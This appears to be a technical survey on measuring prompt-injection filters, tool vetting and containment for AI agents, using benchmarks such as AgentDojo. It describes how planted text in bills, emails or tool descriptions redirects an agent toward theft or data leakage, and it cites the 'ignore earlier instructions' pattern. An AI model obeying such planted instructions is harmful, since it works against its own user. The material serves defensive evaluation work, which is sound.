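# Measuring defences around AI agents: prompt-injection filters, tool vetting and containment

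## The layers around the model and the basic measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. These tools can let it send email, edit files and move money. Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user doesn't know, and an attacker who plants instructions in that material can sometimes make the agent act against its user's interests. Developers therefore put further defences around the model, and usually publish a figure for how many attacks each one stops. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the tester counted and how much ordinary work the agent still completed with the defence in place.

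### How outside text redirects an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. At each turn, the model receives the user's request and everything that has happened so far, then picks a tool and the arguments to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The tool output, meaning the text or data the tool returns, goes into the model's context, and the model picks again until the task is finished.

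One example is an assistant that can read a user's email and calendar and pay bills from the user's bank account. The user asks it to pay the December electricity bill. The assistant calls a tool to open the bill and finds the amount and the payee's account number in the tool output. It then calls another tool to transfer the money and reports that it has paid.

Everything in this loop reaches the model as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. If someone has added a line to the bill asking for as much money as possible to be sent to a different account, the assistant may make that transfer. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is a prompt injection, and it is indirect when it arrives in outside content rather than from the user. For an indirect injection, the attacker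 only has to put text where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the model or the user's computer.

Attackers can also get in through an installed tool. The model has to read a tool's description to use the tool. A skill consists largely of written instructions for the model to follow on a particular kind of task, often packaged with scripts. Christodorescu and colleagues compare both to a program that loads new code while running, with the added difficulty that the source of an instruction is hard to establish. A calendar add-on whose description tells the assistant to copy every invitation to an outside address could mislead the assistant before any hostile email arrives. A malicious script inside the add-on might do harm without fooling the model.

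A workable defence cannot discard every outside instruction. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentDyn* that most instructions in third-party content are harmless and many are necessary, such as a request to log in on a checkout page. The electricity bill itself contains the instructions for where the assistant should send the money.

### Where the layers sit

A layer is one defence outside the model's weights, and a stack is several layers deployed together in a fixed order. The three kinds of layer considered here are filters, tool vetting and containment. They act at different points on the agent's path and have access to different information.

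A filter checks text before the model reads it and flags or removes suspected injections. For the assistant, it checks each email, calendar entry and bill that a tool returns. The filter has access to the exact wording, but not to what the model will do after reading it. Some filters are small classifiers that judge the tool output alone. Others have more context, such as the language model that Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) test in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which receives the user's task and rewrites each output. Filters also differ in how they respond to a detection. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues test aborts the agent, while one that Li and colleagues test discards the entire tool output, including any information the task needed.

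Tool vetting means checking a tool or skill for malicious code or instructions, before or after installation. No user is waiting, so the checker has time to examine source code, descriptions and bundled scripts. However, it mostly can't examine what the tool will return during use. For example, an email tool with no malicious code or instructions passes vetting but can still deliver an attacker's email to the agent.

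Containment limits permissions, data flows, files or networks, and these limits hold even when the model has been fooled. It takes effect when the agent tries to act, and what it can block depends on the exact point where it is applied. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a check on the proposed tool call with a sandbox around its execution. The check has the call's arguments, such as the name of a web service and the body of the message. The sandbox has the network destination and the file that a path actually leads to. In the paper's tests, the check allowed a write to a protected file under an alias, but the sandbox blocked it. However, a sandbox that has only the destination has no basis for refusing a permitted message that contains a password.

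In the bill example, a rule that allows payments only to accounts named in the user's request would stop the attacker's transfer however the injection was worded. It would also block the legitimate payment, because the user never typed the account number. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that handles this problem by holding such actions and passing them to a separate decision-maker, which was another language model in its experiments. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simpler restriction, in which the model chooses the tools it will need before it reads any outside data. Attack success fell to 7.5%, but in 17% of their test cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, as they are when paying a bill.

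### Measures for verdicts and measures for runs

Filters and tool scanners return a verdict on each item, so a test of one produces four counts. Together they form a confusion matrix.

| | Layer flags the item | Layer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is an attack | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Item is harmless | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

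The usual rates are fractions of these counts:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), also called recall or true-positive rate.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is one minus the detection rate.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), also called false-positive rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are attacks.

Suppose a tester gives the assistant's filter 200 emails with injections and 800 harmless ones, and the filter flags 180 of the attacks and 40 of the harmless emails. The detection rate is 90%, the miss rate 10% and the false-alarm rate 5%. Precision is 180 out of 220, or about 82%. Precision depends on the base rate (the share of screened items that are attacks), which the tester set at one fifth. In an ordinary inbox the base rate is tiny, so precision would be much lower.

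None of these rates records whether anyone lost money. For that, testers let the agent work through whole tasks and count runs, a run being one attempt at a user's task from start to finish. Three measures are standard:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.
- Benign utility is the share of unattacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
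- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

An assistant can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker in the same run, so utility under attack cannot be calculated from ASR. In a pilot by Singh and Srinivasa, all 70 attacked runs passed the check on the user's task, including 11 in which the attack did harm. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attacked run as useful only if the assistant completes the user's task without adversarial side effects. *Kairos* measures only whether the agent completed the user's task. A reader comparing two published values of utility under attack should check which definition each one uses.

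### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 attack cases: 240 in the office workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking.

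The environments keep state, so when the agent sends money, the simulated account changes. Fixed code then checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

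Results labelled "AgentDojo" can come from different versions of the test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 attack cases in the version they used. *agentdojo inspect*, a variant listed in the US government's data catalogue, adds a terminal environment and tasks involving mass data theft, and those tasks have since been added to the original. Models and attack texts differ as well. With no defence, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured an ASR of 57.7% on GPT-4o and *Kairos* reports 47.0% on GPT-4.1, while Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, found 13.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over six families of attack. A defence with an ASR of 10% would therefore seem very effective compared with the GPT-4o figure but nearly useless compared with the Gemini one.

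AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly simple. Li and colleagues calculate that they average about 3.5 steps and that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. This favours defences that fix the plan in advance. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful outside instruction.

### What counts as one attack

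A tester can count injected texts, tool outputs, whole tasks, proposed actions or delivered effects. The choice of what to count can change the result more than most defences do.

The same wording can be more dangerous in one place than another, and counting texts doesn't capture this difference. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, found that the same text succeeded 8.9% of the time in a static file and 93.3% of the time as feedback from a tool the agent had just used.

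A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs will interrupt about 7% of runs with seven outputs each, if the errors are independent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) defines its false-positive rate per run, so its figures are not comparable with a classifier's rate per text. Attack success rates similarly depend on whether they are counted per wording or per case. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes give the attacker several wordings and count the case as lost if any of them works, which raised attack success by 10% over their best single wording.

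Tests that score an agent's proposed actions can overstate the attack success rate (ASR). *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a test harness that recorded an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted used. The user's own task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the injection and paid the right bill would count as compromised. Across 258 recorded attack runs, the ASR was 21.7% when scored by tool name alone and 1.2% when scored by tool name and arguments. The harness also counted all 43 of its attack texts as trials, although 39 never reached the agent. After Shaw corrected both problems, one small open model with a published ASR of 62.8% followed none of the 43 attacks.

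Strict scoring can also undercount harm. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's security check requires the attacker's exact goal with the right arguments, so a transfer to the wrong account does not count as a successful attack, even though the user has lost the money. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a broader figure, the share of attacked runs with either an exact success or any call that can change outside state, such as a message or a transfer. For one two-layer stack, the exact ASR was 0.4% and the broader figure was 47.9%. Many of those calls were presumably legitimate steps in the user's task, so the share of runs with real harm probably lies between the two.

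Finally, blocking an action does not always prevent its effect. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* counts an attack as successful if the defence detects it only after the harm is done. This is the right convention for a user who has already lost money, and it requires evidence of what was delivered that is separate from the defence's own log.

### Why low attack success proves little

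An assistant that never does anything has an ASR of zero, but it also completes none of the user's tasks. Several recent defences come close to this in practice. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests a filter called PIGuard on a newer model, shows that a defence can make an assistant much less useful even where there was little risk to remove. The table shows benign utility and ASR for four sets of tests.

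| Source, benchmark and model | Defence | ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos*, AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| | ProtectAI filter | 0.85% | 0% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| | Two layers | 0.4% | 77.5% |
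| | Four layers | 0% | 5.0% |
| *AutoDojo*, AgentDojo attacks, DeepSeek-v4-Pro | None | under 10% | 89.5% |
| | PIGuard filter | 0% | 54.4% |

The four-layer stack that Chen and colleagues tested had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than their two-layer stack, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, while the two-layer stack completed 31.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, which cannot work on tasks designed to require replanning. This explains the zeros in its row. CaMeL might do much better in a deployment with predictable tasks. On AgentDojo, where most plans can be fixed in advance, *Kairos* measured its benign utility at 38.0% with GPT-4.1.

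Benign utility also misses some failures, because some layers disrupt the agent's work only when an attack is present. In *CT0* (2026), a fixed pattern-matching guard allowed none of 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the guard, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the work.

An ASR of zero may also have nothing to do with the defence. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default prompt, and the runs showed that it often put off financial actions as underspecified. The experimenters then told it to act without asking for clarification. Shaw tested a model that failed to produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks, and classed its security as unmeasurable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, without a defence,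 the ASR was zero in AgentDojo's workspace environment, 19% in banking and 58% in Slack, so no layer could have shown any benefit in the workspace. Interpreting an ASR therefore requires at least the same agent's ASR with the layer switched off and its utility with the layer on.

### How much a zero is worth

Chen and colleagues tested each stack in 240 attacked runs, and no attack succeeded against the four-layer stack. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 240 runs, this is 1.25%. A higher true rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, but lower rates remain plausible. At a rate of 1.25%, an assistant that handles thousands of hostile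 emails would still lose a lot of money to theft.

The rule of three also gives the number of runs needed to support a claim. With no successes, 300 runs support a claim that the attack success rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Shaw's best result on a frontier model was no successes in 43 attacks, with a confidence interval up to 8.2%. This upper limit is higher than the 7.0% given by the rule of three because Shaw's interval is two-sided.

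Small samples also limit comparisons. The two stacks' ASRs of 0.4% and 0% differ by a single successful attack in 240 runs, which is too little to favour either. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a fall in ASR from 60% to 35% takes 62 attack cases per condition. The difference in benign utility is far too large to put down to chance, even with only 40 runs per stack. The 95% intervals are roughly 63% to 88% for the two-layer stack and 1% to 17% for the four-layer one.

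It is generous to assume that the 240 runs are independent, because they consist of 40 runs for each of six attack families, using the same tasks. If the six attacks on each task always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 40 independent observations, and the bound would rise to 7.5%. Repeating the same case many times has the same weakness.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. When Chen and colleagues wrote new attacks with the complete four-layer stack in mind, 8 of 100 succeeded.

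## Setting a filter's threshold: missed attacks, false alarms and stopped tasks

Most injection filters give each text a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like an attack. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter flags everything that scores at or above it. An ordinary electricity bill that says "pay immediately to avoid disconnection" might score 0.6, and whether it reaches the assistant depends on the threshold.

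Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran a filter from the company ProtectAI at two thresholds. At the default of 0.5, it detected 85.8% of attacks and flagged 21.6% of harmless prompts about security topics. At 0.002, those figures rose to 91.3% and 32.2%. They regard a threshold this extreme as a sign that the filter's scores fitted their test data poorly, not as a setting worth using.

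### What the summary measures leave out

A tester can avoid committing to one threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not depend on the base rate, but it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and few deployments could tolerate a rate above a few percent.

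Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that examine the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, flagged 77% of attacked sessions and 19% of harmless ones at a threshold fixed on training data. If 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every attacked session it flagged.

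The precision-recall area averages precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, over all detection rates. It changes with the share of attacks in the test set. For the same detector, Abbasi and colleagues calculated an area of 0.16 with 1% attacks, 0.23 with 2% and 0.52 with 10%. Areas from test sets with different shares of attacks are therefore not comparable.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate at a single threshold:

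F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 also depends on the base rate of attacks. A filter with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.88 when half the test items are attacks and 0.14 when one in 1,000 is. F1 can favour filters that interrupt more work. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that, among language models prompted to act as filters, those with a higher F1 generally raised more false alarms. Shire and Kim trained a filter that had an F1 of almost 0.99 but blocked 31% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections.

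The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, usually 1%, is closer to what a developer needs to know. It doesn't depend on how common attacks are, and it describes a setting that someone might use. It doesn't show whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, argued for much lower rates because harmless traffic far outnumbers attacks. At 0.1% false alarms, their filter detected 65.3% of attacks and Meta's Prompt Guard detected 9.4%, although their filter had the advantage of being trained on data from the same benchmark.

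### How many alarms are real

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that, at a fixed threshold, the miss rate and false-alarm rate do not depend on the base rate of attacks. A tester can therefore measure both on a test set of half attacks and half benign inputs, then calculate precision for the expected base rate.

Suppose a filter screens N tool outputs and a share b of them are attacks. It flags TPR × bN attacks and FPR × (1 − b)N harmless outputs. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives precision, and N cancels:

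precision = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR)

If one output in 1,000 is an attack, a filter with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 80 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 outputs, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are attacks, is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 44%. Shire and Kim's filter had an F1 of almost 0.99, but its precision fell from 89% with one attack in ten inputs to 7% with one in a thousand.

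The false-alarm rate in the formula has to be measured on harmless text similar to what the deployment handles. At a 2% attack rate, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 11.7% when Abbasi and colleagues measured false alarms only on ordinary harmless sessions, and 3.9% when they measured them only on harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

Developers rarely know the base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where the base rate is likely to be higher. The assistant could screen only what it reads before a payment, but this would leave its other work unprotected. The same formula applies to a scanner run across a tool marketplace, where b is the share of listings that are malicious.

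A filter with low precision can still be useful. A false alarm that delays a task by a few seconds may be worth accepting before a large transfer, but probably not on every tenth calendar lookup.

### How many harmless tasks stop

One false alarm can be enough to stop a task. A harmless output passes with probability 1 − FPR. If errors are independent, all n outputs in a task pass with probability (1 − FPR)^n, so the share of harmless tasks stopped is:

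1 − (1 − FPR)^n

If any false alarm stops the task, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate per output wrongly stops about 9.6% of tasks with ten outputs and 39% of tasks with 50. Keeping the loss to about 1% of ten-output tasks requires a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The formula can be checked against measurements in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which cover 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, or about 3.5 per task. ProtectAI's filter flagged 30.1% of the outputs. At that rate, the formula gives 71% of tasks stopped, and Liu measured 69.1%. The formula is much less accurate for the first version of Prompt Guard, which flagged 31.9% of outputs and should have stopped about 74% of tasks, but stopped only 53.6%.

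This is probably because false alarms cluster. Outputs from the same tool share a format, and a filter triggered by that format will flag it repeatedly. Several alarms in one task still stop only one task, so clustering lowers the number of stopped tasks. Using the average number of outputs in the formula also overstates the loss somewhat when some tasks are much longer than others.

Clustered false alarms are worse for the users they affect. Another filter in Liu's study, PIGuard, gave the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. An agent with that filter would fail every task that returned this message, even on retries. Testers should therefore count stopped tasks directly where they can, and list the tools responsible.

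### How much the test set matters

Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, a detection rate measured on one test set may not hold on another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares several types of filter on four test sets. A "regime" in the paper is the combination of attacks and harmless text that a filter faces.

They trained the filters on 694 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, injections and harmless prompts. A further 149 prompts served to choose each filter's threshold, which they set to maximise macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless items) and then froze. The first test set was another 149 prompts from the same collections. The other three came from elsewhere:

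- 384 harmful requests and 384 ordinary instructions.
- 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a general injection benchmark.

Akinrele and Gowda repeated the training on three random splits of the data. The table gives average results for a simple classifier based on word frequencies and for two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, fine-tuned as filters. Each cell shows macro-F1, then the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

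| Test set | Word frequencies | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as training | 0.60; 28% | 0.95; 55% | 0.93; 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50; 11% | 0.75; 44% | 0.75; 34% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | 0.81; 23% | 0.64; 11% | 0.73; 35% |
| General injection benchmark | 0.67; 4% | 0.64; 10% | 0.64; 10% |

At the same nominal false-alarm rate, DeBERTa detected 74% of attacks in familiar material and 10% in the general benchmark. The best filter also depended on the measure. On the prompts with attack-like words, the word-frequency classifier had the highest macro-F1 and a higher AUROC than DeBERTa (0.92 against 0.88), but DeBERTa detected more attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. That lead is uncertain because DeBERTa's detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits.

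Adding hand-written rules to RoBERTa for spotting signs of an attack, such as an attempt to cancel earlier instructions, raised its detection rate on the same test set from 11% to 28% but slightly lowered its macro-F1. Akinrele and Gowda also ran ProtectAI's filter without retraining it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 33% of attacks on the general benchmark and 0.3% on the set with attack-like words.

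The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The first test set contains only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and a rate of 1% can't be observed. In addition, many of the attacks are harmful requests typed by a user, not injections inside tool outputs. The large drops between test sets are harder to attribute to these limitations, especially on the general benchmark, which has almost 2,000 harmless prompts.

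### Fixing the threshold before the test

The detection rates in the table are also best cases. Akinrele and Gowda read them off each test set's ROC curve, so they used the test answers to find the threshold that gives 1% false alarms. Liu also picked thresholds using the harmless outputs in the test set, and acknowledges that this favours the filters. A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the real traffic, on which the false-alarm rate may be quite different.

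In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested filters against users trying to push narrow-purpose agents, such as a recipe assistant, outside their role. They followed the more realistic procedure, setting thresholds on 100 harmless queries, aiming for at most 1% false alarms, and then measuring the rate on separate queries. The measured rate ranged from 0.34% to 3.67%, depending on the filter and agent.

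A sample of 100 is too small to do much better. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still appear to meet the target about 19% of the time, by producing at most one false alarm in 100 harmless queries. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

Even a well-measured threshold can fail when the agent's work changes. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four areas of work, such as email and banking, and tested them on a fifth whose tools were all new. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.879, the false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% in familiar areas to 50–72% in new ones.

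Retraining is another reason to set the threshold again. Shire and Kim trained the same filter five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed almost equally well at their own best thresholds, but using one version's threshold on another could have changed the second version's error rates considerably.

A sound test needs separate data for training the filter, setting the threshold and measuring the result. The test's report should give both the target false-alarm rate and the rate measured in the final test.

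Changing the threshold cannot fix some errors. In one of Shire and Kim's training runs, the filter gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on every filter they trained, and no threshold on any filter kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Rescaling the scores did not help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

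### Comparing filters at equal false-alarm rates

Miss rates alone can be misleading, as Wang and colleagues' main results show. On one type of attack, ProtectAI's filter missed 62% and a filter called DataSentinel missed 3%. But ProtectAI's filter flagged none of the harmless queries, while DataSentinel flagged 40%. A filter that flagged 40% of all queries at random would miss 60% of attacks, so judged only by miss rate, it would look slightly better than ProtectAI's.

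To compare filters fairly, the tester first decides what false-alarm rate is acceptable in the deployment. The tester then sets each filter's threshold to produce that rate on the same harmless data, and compares detection rates on the test set. If one filter returns only a yes or no, the tester can instead adjust the others to match its false-alarm rate.

### Delay and the response to an alarm

Filters also take time. Wang and colleagues timed seven of them on one GPU. The average time per query ranged from 0.05 seconds for ProtectAI's filter to 12.4 seconds for JailGuard, which alters the input to see whether the model's response is unstable. If an agent reads ten outputs one after another, ProtectAI's filter adds half a second to the task and JailGuard adds about two minutes. Long documents would probably take longer than these short queries.

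After an alarm, the surrounding software can drop the output, clean it or ask a person. Dropping the electricity bill removes the attacker's line but also the amount due. Liu counts a task as stopped whether the software drops a harmless output or halts to ask a person, and the formula for stopped tasks is based on the same assumption.

Cleaning removes the suspected instructions and passes on the rest, so the assistant may still be able to pay the bill. Besides measuring the filter's detection rate, the tester has to check whether the cleaned text still contains a working attack and whether it has lost facts that the task needs.

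Asking a person about a flagged output preserves the information but adds a much longer delay. With one attack per 1,000 outputs and ten outputs per task, users would face about one question for every nine tasks, and only about one question in 13 would concern a real attack. People who have approved a dozen harmless outputs may well approve the next one without reading it. If they approve a quarter of the flagged attacks, a filter that detects 80% of attacks stops only 60% of them.

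## Choosing test inputs that predict how a filter behaves in use

A developer choosing a filter for the bill-paying assistant usually starts with its scores on public test collections. In use, the filter mostly screens different material, such as calendar records, transaction lists and one-line confirmations. In October 2026, Liu examined how well scores on one kind of text predict scores on another. The study covered fifteen filters, released between 2023 and 2026, and two general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

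### Replaying known-correct tool calls

For each user task, AgentDojo includes a list of tool calls that solves it. Liu's program ran these calls in order, without a language model or any attacks in the environment, and saved each output exactly as AgentDojo would format it for an agent. Because there were no attacks, all 339 outputs were known to be harmless without anyone having to read and label them.

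Liu produced attacks by putting one of AgentDojo's own attack texts in every place an attacker could control, such as the description of a calendar event, and running the same calls again. The program labelled each new output as injected if it differed from the output of the same call in the clean run, and as harmless otherwise. Three attack texts gave 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

Liu first tried a seemingly simpler method, searching each output for the attack text. This failed because AgentDojo writes its outputs in YAML, a text format for structured records that breaks up long lines. The search missed every output carrying one of the attacks and labelled those outputs harmless, so a filter that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

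Replay has limits too. The known-correct calls leave out the detours and error messages that a real agent runs into. The 585 harmless outputs are also only 195 distinct outputs, counted once for each attack text, because they are by definition identical to the clean run. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore amounts to one or two distinct outputs, so a single odd record can move the threshold a long way. For one judge, the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 27% to 75%.

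Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline and returns records in JSON, another structured format. Its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added 62 attack texts from InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, to the shop's product names, which an outside seller might write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

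The third test set was BIPIA, which *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced to test models and defences against indirect injection. Liu used its emails, tables and coding answers to make 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected inputs. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves, and the main results use only the test half.

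### How the rankings changed

The table shows seven of the filters and one judge. It reports false-alarm rates at each filter's default threshold, and detection rates at the threshold that produces 1% false alarms on the same test set.

| Filter | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
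| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not reported | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

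PIGuard detected 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other filter, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Prismor's detection rate was 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron's was 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of the outputs containing AgentDojo's attacks, but also 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same set. Some harmless outputs scored so high that a threshold high enough to let through 99% of the harmless outputs also let through nearly all the attacks.

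Liu measured the agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of filter pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. For false alarms, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67. Ignoring ties, they agreed on the order of about five pairs in six for false alarms, compared with fewer than two in three for detection.

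This is probably because a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold depends only on the harmless text. Tools in both benchmarks return short records full of field names, codes and values, so a filter that mistakes this form for an attack will do so in both. Detection at 1% false alarms also depends on how the attack is worded and where it sits. AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model, for example by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. InjecAgent's are less like direct commands to a model, and Liu placed them inside product names. Prismor's developers had fine-tuned it on collections of prompts, which resemble AgentDojo's attacks more than InjecAgent's.

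Even for false alarms, the order of the filters carried over better than their actual rates. ProtectAI's rate more than doubled between the two agent benchmarks, and Prismor's rose sevenfold. Results on ordinary prose were also poor predictors. ProtectAI's filter flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. For detection, the correlation was 0.28, which with only fifteen filters is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

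### What the filters had seen in training

Liu cites a 2025 comparison by the company mozilla.ai, which used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. PIGuard's developers publish their training data, so Liu searched it for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA document. The training data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails.

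None of the test-half attacks appeared in PIGuard's training data, so its developers had followed normal practice. Leaving the training-half attacks out of the test lowered its detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. However, the same generator produced both halves, and the attacks sit in the same kinds of document, so the score measures how well PIGuard detects attacks similar to those it trained on.

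PIGuard was no better at detecting attacks in a new place when it had trained on their wording. Its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it had not. The second group covers only nine attacks, so the comparison rules out a large benefit from training on the wording but not a small one.

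The Horizon-Labs filter led on both agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five public collections that supplied these examples and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks or from InjecAgent.

Liu concludes that filters work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from only two filters, which also differ in many other ways. The developers of the other thirteen do not publish enough to check. For example, Wolf Defender's developers report testing it on attacks taken from AgentDojo but do not release its training data, so its 73.8% score could partly reflect training on similar attacks. The search also finds only exact copies, so it would miss paraphrased attacks.

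In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, using a language model's internal activations as input. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test items came from the same collections as the training items. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

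One possible cause of the drop is that classifiers learn to recognise which collection a text came from. A separate classifier identified a text's collection 96.6% of the time, and most collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the collection was often enough to label the text correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole drop, because removing the shortcuts found in one model barely changed the result. Developers training a filter can run the same check by holding out each collection in turn.

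### Harmless text that resembles an attack

An agent's everyday outputs may contain few of the harmless texts that are hardest for filters to classify, such as a colleague's email asking the user to ignore an earlier invoice. Testers therefore add such cases.

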